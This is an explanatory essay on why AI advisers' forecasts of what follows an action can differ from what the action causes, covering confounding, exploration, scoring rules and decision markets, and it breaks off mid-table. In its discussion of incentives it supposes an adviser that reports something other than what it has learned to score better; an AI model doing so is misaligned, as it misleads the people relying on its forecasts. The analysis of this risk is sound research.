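# Random exploration and the causal meaning of AI advisers' forecasts

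## What is the difference between what follows an action and what the action causes?

Here, an AI adviser is a system that forecasts the outcome of each action someone might take. A person, a rule or another program (the chooser) uses the forecasts to pick an action, usually the one with the best forecast. The adviser learns from the outcomes that followed past actions, but the chooser needs forecasts of what each action would cause. What follows an action can differ from what the action causes.

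The blogger Dynomight gives the example of vitamin D in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* (2025), an essay on government by betting market. People with high vitamin D levels die less often, but they are also richer, thinner and less likely to smoke. A forecaster should therefore expect them to live longer even if the vitamin does nothing. Randomised trials, which remove those other differences, suggest the vitamin might help a little.

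### The advice loop

One round of advice runs like this:

1. A situation arises, and the adviser sees some of the facts about it.
2. The chooser draws up a set of candidate actions.
3. The adviser gives an action-conditional forecast for each: a probability distribution over the outcomes, supposing the chooser takes that action.
4. The chooser takes one action.
5. The outcome of that action goes into the record. The outcomes of the other actions never happen, so nobody sees them.

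*Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a company choosing between solar and wind energy. An expert gives solar a 2/3 chance of making a profit and wind a 2/5 chance. If the company believes the expert, it builds solar and later learns whether solar makes a profit, but the forecast for wind is never checked. Online shops have the same problem because their logs hold results only for the offers they showed, so *A Map of Bandits for E-commerce* (2021) likens evaluating a new selection rule on old logs to causal inference.

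The loop also appears in current safety proposals. *AI Safety* (2026) describes a software agent that proposes to install a patch. A separate predictor estimates the likely benefits and harms, and fixed criteria then determine whether the action is allowed, sent to a human or blocked. If the action is blocked, nobody learns what the patch would have done.

### Seeing and doing

The observational probability, P(Y | A=a), is how often outcome Y occurs in the cases where the chooser took action a. For the energy company, it is the share of the wind farms it built that made money. The interventional probability, P(Y | do(a)), is how often Y would occur if someone imposed action a regardless of the circumstances. In the example, it is the share of wind farms that would make money if the company built one on every site on its list.

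The "do" notation goes back to a 1995 paper by the computer scientist Judea Pearl. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) describes the distinction as one between seeing and doing, and contrasts asking what a symptom tells us about a disease with asking whether an aspirin will cure a headache. *From Dependence to Causation* (2016) points out that the two probabilities can in principle differ by any amount. Getting from one to the other requires assumptions about what causes what.

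A common reason for the gap is a confounder, something that influences both the choice of action and the outcome. If the company builds wind farms only where its engineers have measured strong winds, wind strength is a confounder, and the wind farms do well partly because their sites are windy.

### The asthma patients

The best-known case comes from American medicine. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a large project in the mid-1990s to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. One of the methods tested produced rules that a person could read, and one rule was that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying than other patients.

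The pattern was real. Hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than pneumonia patients overall. Without hospital care, their risk would have been much higher. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to admit would have sent home some of the patients who most needed care.

Better prediction would not have helped. The project's most accurate models were neural networks, and the researchers reasoned that these had surely learned the asthma pattern too, since the rule-based system had. They decided not to use the networks on patients because nobody could inspect them for other patterns like it. Caruana and colleagues later fitted a modern but readable model to the records of 14,199 patients and found the asthma pattern again. They also found apparent benefits from chronic lung disease and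 a history of chest pain, which they suspected had the same origin.

The explanation rests on doctors' judgement, not on an experiment. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a later account of the episode, is more tentative and qualifies each step with "probably". It adds that people with asthma tend to notice breathing trouble and seek help sooner. If so, part of their advantage came from their own habits rather than from anything the hospital did.

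In the notation above, the models estimated P(death | asthma) under the care hospitals were then giving, but the decision whether to send a patient home depended on P(death | asthma, do(send home)).

The same thing happens when there is a forecast for each action, as an invented example shows. A hospital has 1,000 pneumonia patients, 200 with severe cases and 800 with mild ones. Intensive care cuts a severe patient's risk of death from 50% to 20%, while 5% of mild patients die with or without it. The doctors can see how ill each patient is, and they send 90% of the severe cases and 10% of the mild ones to intensive care. The adviser has data only on where each patient went and whether they died.

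| | Intensive care | Deaths there | Home | Deaths there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe cases | 180 | 36 | 20 | 10 |
| Mild cases | 80 | 4 | 720 | 36 |
| All patients | 260 | 40 (15.4%) | 740 | 46 (6.2%) |

The adviser forecasts a 15.4% risk of death in intensive care and 6.2% at home, and both figures fit the record perfectly. Yet if the hospital put everyone in intensive care, 8% would die, compared with 14% if it sent everyone home. These interventional probabilities rank the two actions in the opposite order from the forecasts because severity, the confounder, affects both where patients are sent and how likely they are to die.

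Suppose the hospital starts sending patients wherever the forecast death rate is lower. Everyone goes home, deaths rise from 86 per thousand to 140, and the adviser corrects its home forecast to 14%. That is still lower than the 15.4% forecast for intensive care, so everyone keeps going home. The home forecast is now exactly right, and the intensive care forecast goes untested because no patient enters intensive care. Checking the latest forecasts against the latest outcomes would therefore reveal no problem, although an administrator would notice the damage by comparing total deaths before and after the change.

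Other numbers can produce the same result as the invented ones. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2023) proves that, even with a single yes-or-no fact about each patient and without extreme treatment effects, a non-trivial subset of prediction models harm patients once doctors act on them, yet still separate high risks from low ones well in the data gathered afterwards. The data can also mislead in the opposite direction. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) describes models that flag patients likely to return to hospital. When a flag prompts follow-up care that keeps the patient well, a useful forecast looks like a mistake.

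### Propensity, support and exploration

Whether a record can reveal causal effects depends on how the chooser selected its actions. The propensity of an action is the probability that the chooser takes it, given everything the chooser used to decide. *Safe Exploration for Optimizing Contextual Bandits* (2020) defines it this way for programs that repeatedly see a situation, act, and learn the reward of only the action they took (the "contextual bandit" problem). In the invented hospital, the propensity for intensive care is 0.9 for a severe case and 0.1 for a mild one. The overall share of patients sent to intensive care, 0.26, is not the propensity for either kind of case.

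The support is the set of actions whose propensity is above zero, and full support means that it includes every candidate action. If the doctors had sent every severe case to intensive care, "home" would have been outside the support for those patients, and no amount of data would have revealed the 50% risk. Textbooks call the requirement of full support "positivity". *Causal Inference Book Part I* (2019), a reader's notes on one such textbook, gives the example of doctors who always give a heart transplant to patients in critical condition, which leaves no untreated critical patients for comparison.

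Exploration means letting a random draw, rather than the forecasts, settle some of the choices. The exploration rate, ε, is the share of choices settled this way. In *Decision Selection Bias*, the economist Robin Hanson imagines a decision-maker who rolls two dice and, on a double one, flips a coin to decide whether to change a policy, so ε is 1/36. Random choice is easier to accept for policies or advertisements than for treating pneumonia. Caruana and colleagues note that randomising patients' care to get cleaner data is usually unethical.

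### What a good score rewards

An adviser also needs a reason to be accurate, and forecasters have long used scores to provide one. Brier (1950) wrote *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* for the US Weather Bureau, where the worry was that forecasters would game the scoring system by reporting something other than what they expected. His remedy is still used as the Brier score. If a forecaster announces probability p for an event that either happens (y = 1) or does not (y = 0), the score is (p − y)², and lower scores are better.

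Suppose the forecaster believes that the chance of rain is q and announces p. The expected penalty is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The second term does not depend on the announcement, and the first is zero when p = q and positive otherwise, so the forecaster does best to announce q. If the forecaster believes the chance of rain is 0.3, the average penalty is 0.21 for an honest report of 0.3, 0.25 for a report of 0.5, and 0.30 for a report of 0, meaning "no rain".

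A scoring rule is proper if reporting one's true belief gives the best expected score. It is strictly proper if every other report gives a worse expected score, as with the Brier score. Chen and colleagues mention that paying the expert five dollars whatever happens is proper but useless.

The calculation assumes that q doesn't depend on what the forecaster announces. That assumption is safe when forecasting rain, but in the advice loop the announcement influences which action the chooser takes, and therefore which forecast is scored.

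Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, set out a theorem that a strictly proper scoring rule gives the best average score over many cases exactly when the forecasts equal the conditional distribution of the outcome given the inputs. When the action is one of those inputs, that distribution is the observational probability. On the invented hospital's original record, the misleading forecasts of 15.4% and 6.2% receive an average Brier penalty of about 0.077. An adviser that correctly reported the causal figures the hospital needs, 8% and 14%, would receive a higher penalty of about 0.083.

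### Where the question arose

Hanson came to the problem through betting markets. Hanson (1996), in *Policy Markets*, imagined assets that pay a dollar if, for example, Bill Clinton wins the election and a war follows. Their prices could be used to work out the probability of war given a Clinton victory. Decision markets extend this to any choice: each action has its own set of bets, and bets on actions not taken are cancelled. By the time of a talk in October 1999, Hanson (1999), in *Decision Markets*, was proposing that people read such prices as the consequences of decisions, and already had a slide headed "Trouble: More-Informed Decider". If a company's board knows more than the traders do, the share price conditional on keeping the chief executive partly reflects what the board must have known to make that choice. Hanson later named this problem decision selection bias and thinks it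 is rare and avoidable, but Dynomight takes the opposite view, as the title shows.

Machine learning researchers encountered the problem in advertising. In *Learning from Logged Implicit Exploration Data*, Strehl, Langford and Kakade (2010) explained why the obvious method fails, which is to fit a model to past displays and then show the advertisement with the highest predicted reward. If the log holds one advertisement a million times and another a hundred times, the fitting procedure sacrifices accuracy on the rare one to gain accuracy on the common one, and the model may then pick the rare one. This failure comes from a shortage of data and can occur without a confounder.

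A third line of work concerns AI systems that only predict. By 2012, researchers were writing about "oracle" AIs, which would only answer questions. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposed a successor called Scientist AI, whose only actions are to compute probabilities for answers. In the latest version, described in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), users can ask what a given action would lead to, and the system treats the action as an intervention, in the do(a) sense. This is the right question to ask, but the answer still has to come from a fixed body of data, and Bengio and colleagues grant that an honest prediction can be wrong when the data are thin or the starting assumptions are poor.

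An adviser can therefore fail a chooser in two separate ways. First, it may be unable to learn what an action causes. The pneumonia models, which had no stake in patients' outcomes, went wrong because the records could not show how asthmatic patients would fare at home. Second, an adviser may have no reason to report what it has learned. Even if it knew the effect of every action exactly, it might do better under some scoring schemes by reporting something else.

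## When do forecasts match causal effects without any exploration?

An adviser that learns from past outcomes can get causal effects right without any random choices, but only if the record meets two conditions. First, there must be no hidden confounder, which means that among cases that look the same to the adviser, the choice of action doesn't depend on anything else that affects the outcome. Second, there must be full support, which means that the chooser sometimes takes each action in every kind of case.

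### Deriving the two conditions

Write x for the facts the adviser sees about a case and u for everything else that affects the outcome. To find the causal effect of action a in cases that look like x, average over u as it occurs among all such cases:

P(Y | do(a), x) = Σ_u P(Y | a, x, u) · P(u | x)

The record gives a different average, over u as it occurs in the cases where the chooser took a:

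P(Y | A=a, x) = Σ_u P(Y | a, x, u) · P(u | A=a, x)

The two differ only in the last factor, and Bayes' rule connects those factors:

P(u | A=a, x) = P(u | x) · P(A=a | x, u) / P(A=a | x)

The fraction at the end is how often the chooser takes a in cases with a particular u, divided by how often the chooser takes it in all cases that look like x. If the choice doesn't depend on u, the fraction is 1 and the observational probability equals the interventional one. Full support is needed to keep the denominator above zero. If the chooser never takes a in cases that look like x, the fraction is zero divided by zero, and the record has no information about a in those cases.

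In the invented hospital of the previous section, the adviser couldn't see how ill each patient was. Severe cases were 20% of all patients but 69% of those in intensive care (0.2 × 0.9 / 0.26), which is why intensive care looked so dangerous. If the adviser can see severity, it can work out the true effect of intensive care on each group from the same 1,000 patients, without any randomisation, because the doctors had sent a few severe patients home and a few mild ones to intensive care. But it has to assume that severity was the only relevant thing guiding the doctors, which it can't confirm from the record.

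### Four advice loops

The table applies the two conditions to four common arrangements.

| Loop | Hidden confounder? | Full support? |
|---|---|---|
| A program always takes the best forecast | No | No |
| A human chooser has private information | Yes, if the information bears on the outcome | Often |
| News arrives between forecast and choice | Yes, if the news affects both the choice and the outcome | Often |
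| An adviser learns from past experts' decisions | Yes, unless it sees everything relevant the experts used | Only where experts treated similar cases differently |

**A program that always takes the best forecast** acts only on forecasts that the adviser computed from facts it can see. Two cases that look the same to the adviser, under the same version of its model, get the same action, so a hidden fact cannot influence the choice. For the same reason, one action has a propensity of 1 and every other has a propensity of 0. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) encounters this problem when it examines what an observer can infer about an AI system from its actions. The paper notes that assuming positive probabilities rules out fully deterministic behaviour, though the assumption might be reasonable if the AI explores for a while before it settles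 on a course.

Forecasts can differ from causal effects when a human chooser has private information about the outcome. A manager who reads the forecasts may also know that a project's best engineer is about to resign. The projects she approves will then differ from the ones she rejects in a way the adviser can't see. The error can go in either direction, since intensive care looked worse than it was and the wind farms looked better. More data doesn't help, because it only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong quantity. Private reasons that have nothing to do with the outcome are harmless. If the manager sometimes picks a supplier because she likes its logo, her choices add variety to the record without biasing it.

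**News between forecast and choice.** Suppose that on Monday an adviser forecasts whether a product launch would succeed. On Wednesday a market report arrives, equally likely to be good or bad. A launch succeeds 80% of the time after a good report and 40% of the time after a bad one, and the company launches only after a good one. The accurate Monday forecast of success if the company launches is 80%, and the success rate of actual launches will match it. But if the company sees that figure and commits to the launch on Monday, its chance of success is 60%.

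A new forecast on Wednesday, made after the adviser has seen the report, removes the confounder. But the company never launches after a bad report, so the adviser has no data from which to learn the 40%.

Both conditions can fail for **an adviser trained on past experts' decisions**. The pneumonia records lacked support for treating asthmatic patients at home, and *A Smoothed Analysis of the Greedy Algorithm for the Linear Contextual Bandit* (Kannan, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) gives other examples. Lenders learn whether applicants repay only if they grant the loan, and courts learn whether people reoffend on release only if they release them. If the loan officers also met the applicants but the adviser sees only the forms, there is also a hidden confounder. Disagreement among experts helps with support. When two officers treat identical applications differently for reasons unrelated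 to repayment, the record contains something close to an experiment.

### How one bad start can last

The program that always takes the best forecast has no hidden confounder, which makes it look like the safest of the four. But its missing support can still cause problems, as a small example shows.

A company has long used a supplier that delivers on time half the time. A new supplier would deliver on time 60% of the time, but nobody knows this yet. The program gives the new supplier three trial orders and from then on always picks the supplier with the better forecast. With probability 0.4³ = 0.064, all three orders arrive late. In that case, an adviser that forecasts the plain average gives the new supplier a 0% chance of delivering on time. A more cautious adviser, which adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record, gives it 20%. Both forecasts are below the old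 supplier's 50%, so the program never tries the new supplier again and the forecast is never corrected. The company loses an average of one on-time delivery in every ten orders, indefinitely.

One success in three, like three failures, leaves the newcomer's forecast below 50%, so the program has a 35% chance of dropping the newcomer right after the trial. Later runs of bad luck can also lead the program to drop it. If the old supplier's forecast stays at 50% and ties go to the newcomer, the program eventually drops the newcomer, the better supplier, about 59% of the time.

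Overly optimistic forecasts correct themselves. If a poor supplier gets lucky in its three trials, the program keeps ordering from it, late deliveries accumulate, and the forecast falls. The errors that persist therefore tend to be pessimistic forecasts about actions the program has stopped taking. The adviser's scores would not reveal these errors, as in the example of the hospital that sent everyone home.

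Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025), in *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, work out when this trap exists. They call the rule of always taking the action with the best forecast "greedy", and they assume that the adviser starts with a finite list of possible worlds, one of which is true. The rule succeeds if its average loss per decision, compared with always taking the best action, shrinks towards zero. They prove that it succeeds from any starting data exactly when learning any inferior action's true average result is enough to reveal that the action is inferior. Otherwise there is a "decoy", a false world in which an inferior action is best and has the same average result as in the true world. The greedy rule can then keep choosing that action forever, with a probability that is positive but may be very small.

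For the company, the decoy is a world in which the new supplier delivers only 20% of orders on time. Every order from the old supplier fits that world and the true one equally well. If the adviser knew that the two suppliers' on-time rates added up to 110%, it could rule out the decoy, since learning the old supplier's 50% rate would reveal the new supplier's 60%.

### When the forecast itself changes the outcome

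*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) distinguishes two ways a set of forecasts can be correct. A set is observationally correct if it gives the true outcome probabilities for every action that has some chance of being taken once the forecasts are released, and counterfactually correct if it does so for the actions that have no chance. The company's forecasts are observationally correct but counterfactually wrong. Which actions fall into each group depends on the forecasts. If the adviser had given the newcomer 60%, the program would have chosen it, and the old supplier would have become the unobserved one.

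The main interest is in forecasts that change what they forecast. Suppose an adviser publishes a single probability that Covid-19 cases will be high. If the probability is above one half, the government imposes social distancing and cases stay low. If it is one half or below, the government does nothing and cases are high. No probability the adviser could publish would be correct. Suppose the adviser instead gives a forecast for each action, predicting high cases without distancing and low cases with it. The government then imposes distancing, cases stay low, and both forecasts are true.

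The second version works because the forecasts affect cases only through the government's action. Boeken and colleagues call the outcome given the action forecast-invariant if its probabilities don't depend on which forecasts the adviser issued. Their Theorem 1 starts from a causal diagram, a drawing of which things influence which, and considers every possible world that fits the diagram. The following statements are then either all true or all false:

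- In every such world, some set of forecasts is observationally correct.
- In every such world, some set of forecasts is correct for all actions, taken or not.
- In every such world, the outcome given the action is forecast-invariant.
- In the diagram, once the action is known, no open path connects the forecast to the outcome.

The proof covers two cases. If the forecast can affect the outcome only through the action, each action has fixed outcome probabilities, and an adviser that reports them is correct. For the case where the forecast also has a side route to the outcome, Boeken and colleagues construct a world in which that route always makes the outcome differ from the forecast, as in the first Covid example. So when the diagram contains a side route, it can't by itself guarantee that a correct forecast exists, though a forecast with a side route may still be correct.

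An AI adviser's forecast could plausibly affect the outcome other than through the choice of action. If an adviser gives a software fix a 95% chance of working, for example, the engineers may test it less carefully, which makes it more likely to fail. Boeken and colleagues concede that forecast-invariance, which rules out such effects, may be hard to justify in practice.

A human chooser's private information also stops forecasts from matching causal effects, even without a side route. Suppose the adviser forecasts that a project will do badly and the manager approves it anyway. She probably had strong private reasons, so projects approved despite bad forecasts may do better than similar projects approved after good ones. For this reason, Boeken and colleagues assume in their main results that nothing hidden influences both action and outcome. In an appendix, they extend the theorem to advisers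 that also see facts about each case.

Theorem 1 establishes that a correct forecast exists, which is no guarantee that an adviser will find it. For that, Boeken and colleagues need full support again. They prove that if every action keeps a positive probability whatever the forecasts are, and the outcome is forecast-invariant, then refitting the adviser to the resulting data gives correct forecasts, and further refitting leaves them unchanged. The proof assumes unlimited data and a model flexible enough to represent the truth. (Whether an adviser would then report what it has found depends on how it is scored, which a later section takes up.)

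### The case against exploring

A body of research looks for ways to do without full support, because exploration can mean giving a patient the treatment that currently looks worse for the benefit of later patients. *Mostly Exploration-Free Algorithms for Contextual Bandits* (Bastani, Bayati and Khosravi, 2017) shows that always choosing the action with the best forecast can be enough when the cases are varied.

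The main result covers two actions. Each case has a list of measured features, x, and the expected outcome of each action is a weighted sum of those features, with a separate set of unknown weights for each action. (Related formulas, such as logistic regression, also work.) The adviser estimates both sets of weights from past cases, and the program takes the action with the better forecast.

That can work because patients with different features may get different treatments. Suppose the features are measured relative to the average patient, so they can be positive or negative. If bad luck makes treatment B look worse than A for one patient, the same weights make B look better for a patient with the opposite features. That second patient gets B, and the result helps correct the weights.

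Bastani and colleagues rely on a condition they call covariate diversity. For any direction u in the space of features, the cases with x·u ≥ 0 must still vary in every direction. In symbols, the smallest eigenvalue of E[x xᵀ 1{x·u ≥ 0}] must be at least some λ₀ > 0, whatever u is. Each action then looks best in at least a share λ₀/x²_max of cases, however wrong the current estimates are, where x_max is the largest possible length of x. Under this condition and some standard technical ones, the total loss from choosing wrongly grows only with the logarithm of the number of decisions, and no method can achieve a better rate. By contrast, the company with the unlucky supplier loses the same amount on every order, so its total loss grows in proportion to the number of orders.

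This gets around the support condition without meeting it, because the program still chooses one treatment with certainty for any particular patient. The adviser's forecasts for the other treatment depend on the assumption that one formula holds for everybody, so that results from patients who got B carry over to patients who never would. If the formula is wrong, the forecasts of B for those patients may be wrong too, and there will be no outcomes to correct them.

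Covariate diversity also fails whenever the formula includes a constant term, which allows one action to be better than the other by a fixed amount for everyone. Unlucky early results can then make the better action look worse in every case. In the supplier example, the formula is only a constant. With more than two actions, or without covariate diversity, Bastani and colleagues can prove only that the greedy rule succeeds with some probability, because it may drop a good action early.

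Kannan and colleagues relax the requirements on the cases. In their model an adversary may choose the cases, but a little random noise then disturbs every feature. If a single set of weights governs all the actions, the greedy rule needs no starting data, and its loss per decision shrinks towards zero. If each action has its own weights, the adviser needs a "warm start", meaning some initial observations of every action. The number required doesn't grow with the number of decisions, but it does grow as the noise gets smaller. Kannan and colleagues show that without enough of these observations, there are simple examples in which the greedy rule has a constant chance of losing something on every decision indefinitely. So someone has to try each action at the beginning, which is itself a modest amount of exploration.

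Their guarantee also concerns choices and implies little about the accuracy of forecasts. An action that is rarely the best may keep a badly wrong forecast forever, because the error rarely leads to a worse choice. That is acceptable for a shop that only wants to show the right advertisement, but less so for a chooser who uses the forecasts for rejected actions to judge how much worse they would have been.

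*Greedy Algorithm almost Dominates in Smoothed Contextual Bandits* (2020) proves that the greedy rule comes close to the best possible rate of loss when outcomes are weighted sums and cases are sufficiently diverse. Bastani and colleagues cite a comparison on 524 public datasets in which the greedy rule beat a wide range of exploring methods on more than 400. Slivkins and colleagues, however, consider the results of large-scale experiments mixed. Their own analysis suggests that the rule needs both varied cases and a formula with a fixed set of weights to succeed. If the adviser assumes only that similar cases have similar outcomes, the greedy rule fails in almost all instances.

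Actions can also gain support from chance when nobody set out to explore. *RIE-Greedy* (Li, de Queiroz Casanova and colleagues, 2026) studies advisers whose training stops when accuracy on a randomly chosen part of the data stops improving. The random split makes the forecasts vary from one training run to the next, so the top-ranked action sometimes changes. *When Greedy Sampling Explores* (2026) studies programs that draw their actions at random while staying close to a reference rule that is itself random. Staying close to that rule provides enough exploration, but the effect fades as the program concentrates on its top-ranked actions.

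An adviser that picks one of two discounts for each of a million shoppers might meet the conditions for doing without exploration. The shoppers differ in many ways, the program acts directly on the forecasts, and a simple formula may be roughly right. An adviser on mergers or security patches probably wouldn't meet them. It has fewer and less comparable cases to learn from, its model is more complicated, and one option may well be better in every case. Li and colleagues add that the older results assume an unchanging world, and that it is hard in practice to check whether the cases are varied enough.

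Bastani and colleagues' Greedy-First method offers a partial check. It starts by always taking the action with the best forecast, and monitors how varied the cases are in which each action has been tried. If the variety for any action grows too slowly, the method switches to an algorithm that explores. Greedy-First always ends up switching when one action is worse for everybody, because a good rule would rarely take that action and so would gather little data about it. The adviser would have similarly little data about an action that only had an unlucky start, and has to try the action again to tell the two cases apart.

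## How far do forecasts drift from causal effects in practice?

Measuring the gap requires both the observational and the causal probability, and ordinary records supply only the observational one. The clearest evidence comes from a betting market whose organiser fixed the causal odds in advance. Its forecasters were people, so it is only an analogy for AI advisers. Research on medical risk models and on screening job applicants does concern computer models that advise a decision-maker, but the medical results come from theory and simulation, and the hiring models ran only on past records.

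### A market in two coins

*Futarchy's fundamental flaw* takes its title from Hanson's word for government by decision market. In 2025 Bolton Bailey, a user of the play-money betting site Manifold, turned one of Dynomight's thought experiments into a real market. Hanson, in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, quotes the rules:

- Coin A lands heads 60% of the time.
- Coin B is a trick coin. There is a 59% chance that it always lands heads and a 41% chance that it always lands tails.
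- Twenty-four hours before trading ends, the organiser reveals which kind of coin B is.
- When trading ends, the organiser flips only the coin with the higher price. A contract on that coin pays $1 for heads and nothing for tails. People who bet on the other coin get their money back.

Coin A was the better choice before the reveal, by 60% to 59%. The traders knew this but quickly bid B up to about $0.90, according to *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate*, an article from the site's newsletter. Another user opened derivative markets on both coins to try to correct the prices, but the discrepancy remained.

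The traders were not being foolish. Suppose someone buys a contract on B at price x before the reveal. If B always lands heads, its price rises after the reveal, the organiser flips it and the contract pays $1. If B always lands tails, other traders will probably sell, A will finish with the higher price, and the buyer will get x back. Let q be the chance of that refund when B is a tails coin. With chance 1 − q, B finishes on top anyway and the buyer loses everything. The buyer breaks even when

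x = 0.59 · 1 + 0.41 · q · x, which gives x = 0.59 / (1 − 0.41q).

The contract is worth $0.59, the interventional probability, if there are no refunds (q = 0), and $1 if refunds are certain (q = 1), because the buyer then cannot lose. A price of $0.90 implies that 1 − 0.41q is about 0.656, so q is about 84%. This estimate assumes that traders cared only about their expected winnings.

The denominator can also be written 0.59 + 0.41(1 − q), which is the chance that the organiser flips B at all. The break-even price is therefore the share of heads among the cases in which the organiser flips B, which is the observational probability. A price of $0.90 can be an excellent forecast of what follows the choice of B and still be 31 points too high as a forecast of what choosing B would cause. A far smaller gap is enough to reverse the ranking, because B's break-even price passes A's 60 cents as soon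 as q exceeds about 4%.

In this market the bias did not harm the choice, because everyone knew what B was by the time trading ended and the prices could reflect it. A chooser who follows the closing prices gets heads about 84% of the time (0.59 + 0.41 × 0.6), against 60% for someone who commits to A at the start. The early price of B can harm only someone who treats it as a causal forecast and acts before learning what B is.

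Dynomight then proposed a version in which the closing price is also misleading. Each day the organiser draws a number from 1 to 30. If it is 1, the market ends immediately. If it is 2, the organiser reveals B. Otherwise nothing happens. The two events are equally likely to come first, so a tails coin leads to a refund half the time. If q is 0.5, B should trade at about $0.74. If the market ends before the reveal, the organiser flips B even though A is better.

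The mistake loses only one percentage point with these coins, but the loss could easily be larger with others. Under the same rules, B would trade above A whenever its chance of being a heads coin exceeded about 43%, so a chooser who followed the prices could lose as much as 17 points in the rounds that end early.

### How much one play-money market shows

The Manifold newsletter calls the set-up artificial because the traders knew the exact odds, the organiser had promised to reveal the truth about one option before the market closed, and the market's own prices determined the result. It compares the problem to gerrymandering, a real defect of representative government that careful design can limit.

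Only the promised reveal is essential to the bias. Exact odds make the error easy to see, but traders who guessed at 59% would reason the same way. Either prices or a person could make the choice, as long as the chooser drops B on learning that it is a tails coin. The experiment shows that ordinary traders notice the refund and price it in without anyone manipulating the market. But because it was a single market using play money, it could not show how often real decisions follow the same pattern.

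A second Manifold experiment went better for futarchy. A user, Tumbles, played a best-of-seven match of rock-paper-scissors against the site. Before each round, Tumbles locked in a move and opened three markets, one for each move Manifold could make, on whether Manifold would win the match. Manifold played the move with the highest price, and bets on the other two were cancelled. Manifold won 4–3. Picking moves at random would win such a match half the time, and the newsletter's writer doesn't consider the result a meaningful test. A more convincing win would have shown that the market chose good moves, but a market can do that even when its prices are wrong.

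### Hanson's reply

Hanson accepts the coin results. His own calculations put the price of B well above 59 cents in both versions, and he agrees that basing decisions on a naive reading of such prices would be a mistake. He attributes decision selection bias to the order of events, in which prices form before information arrives and someone then uses that information to decide.

In *Decision Selection Bias*, Hanson graphs the two unknown share prices in his example of the board and its chief executive, one if the board dismisses the executive and one if it doesn't. Traders know only that the pair of prices lies somewhere inside an oval, while the board knows the exact point. Averaged over the whole oval, the price is higher with dismissal. But the board keeps the executive only at the points where keeping gives the higher price, so the price conditional on keeping is an average over those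 points alone. In Hanson's example, this average is higher than the price conditional on dismissal, so the market wrongly indicates that keeping the executive is better.

The same thing happens with coin B. An option whose value is very uncertain gains most from what the chooser learns later, because the chooser will drop it if the news is bad.

Hanson drew that oval to produce a bad case, and he shows a range of others to support his view that the problem is rare. His point is fair for the ranking of the actions, which is often right even when the two estimates are inaccurate. But how often bad cases occur among drawn ovals is weak evidence of how often they occur among companies, and someone who wants to know how much better one action is than another needs accurate estimates.

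He proposes several ways to break the sequence. One is to let people trade if they know what the decision-maker knows, so that the price reflects their information. Another is for the decision-maker to announce the decision shortly before making it, so that traders needn't worry about what may come to light in between. *Decision Selection Bias* adds that the organisers should measure prices over a short, known period and pay more for information just before it begins.

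If nobody knows when the decision will come, as in the daily draw, Hanson would hold a market just before each moment it could be made, with three options: flip coin A, flip coin B, or wait. A bet on B then pays out only if the organiser flips B now, based on what is known now, so the prospect of a later reveal no longer inflates the bet's price.

His last remedy is to make some decisions at random. Adopting bad proposals by lot would be expensive, so he suggests randomly rejecting perhaps 5% of the proposals that the market would otherwise have adopted. He expects this to give good estimates of what happens without a change, but concedes that the estimates for adopted proposals could still be biased. (Critics object that so small a share would barely move the prices.)

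For an AI adviser, the first two remedies mean giving it everything the chooser knows and asking for the forecast at the last moment, as with the Wednesday forecast of the product launch. That is harder when the chooser's information is confidential or an unwritten hunch. *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* gives the example of President Trump declaring a no-fly zone, from which people would infer that he was in a combative mood and might do other things that could lead to nuclear war. A forecast of war given a no-fly zone would include the effect of his mood, which no one can supply to a market in advance.

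### When approval is itself a signal

If the market makes the decision, the president's mood no longer distorts the forecasts, but a common rejoinder to Hanson is that the traders' own beliefs can distort them instead. Suppose someone proposes building a giant bronze bull in Times Square, at a cost of half a billion dollars, as a monument to prosperity. The bull would do slightly more harm than good. But if traders believe that the market approves such extravagance only when the economy is strong, they will treat approval as a sign of good times, and bets on national welfare given approval will become more valuable.

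Suppose, for illustration, that welfare is 100 in good times and 50 in bad times, that each is equally likely, and that the bull lowers welfare by 2 in either case. Suppose also that the market approves the bull in 80% of good times and 20% of bad times. Average welfare given approval is 0.8 × 98 + 0.2 × 48 = 88, and given rejection it is 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 50 = 60. The bull therefore appears to add 28 points, although it subtracts 2. Conversely, if approving a useful bailout signals that a crisis is coming, welfare given approval looks low, and the market may reject the bailout.

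Taken literally, though, the example fails. If the price given approval is always higher, the market approves the bull in good times and bad, so approval is no longer a signal about the economy. The argument works only if each trader has some private information about the economy that prices haven't yet combined, so that each still learns something from the final decision.

Another difficulty is that a trader whose own bid lifts the bull above the alternative can't treat the result as evidence that other people know the economy is strong. If she has paid more than she thinks the bull is worth, she should expect to lose money. This should reduce the bias as the market nears its close, although traders may not know whose bid will be decisive. The coin market doesn't help us judge the Bronze Bull argument, because its news came from outside the market.

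The argument doesn't apply well to a single AI adviser. If a program always picks the option with the best forecast, there is no hidden confounder, so the adviser can't learn anything from an option's approval. The argument would apply better to a group of advisers, or of people and advisers, who each know something different and whose combined forecasts determine the decision.

### Medical models that look good and do harm

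Medical risk models are closer to AI advisers, since they are computer programs whose forecasts guide a chooser. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, by van Amsterdam and colleagues, describes a hypothetical hospital that gives palliative radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer and wants to reduce overtreatment. The hospital builds a model that predicts six-month survival from the tumour's growth rate, and decides to treat only patients with a good forecast because they will live long enough to justify the side effects. Patients with fast-growing tumours lose the treatment because those tumours are deadlier, even though radiotherapy helped these patients most, since fast-growing tumours respond better to it.

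The table fills in the story with invented numbers, for equal numbers of patients with each kind of tumour.

| | Survival with radiotherapy | Survival without | Old policy | New policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
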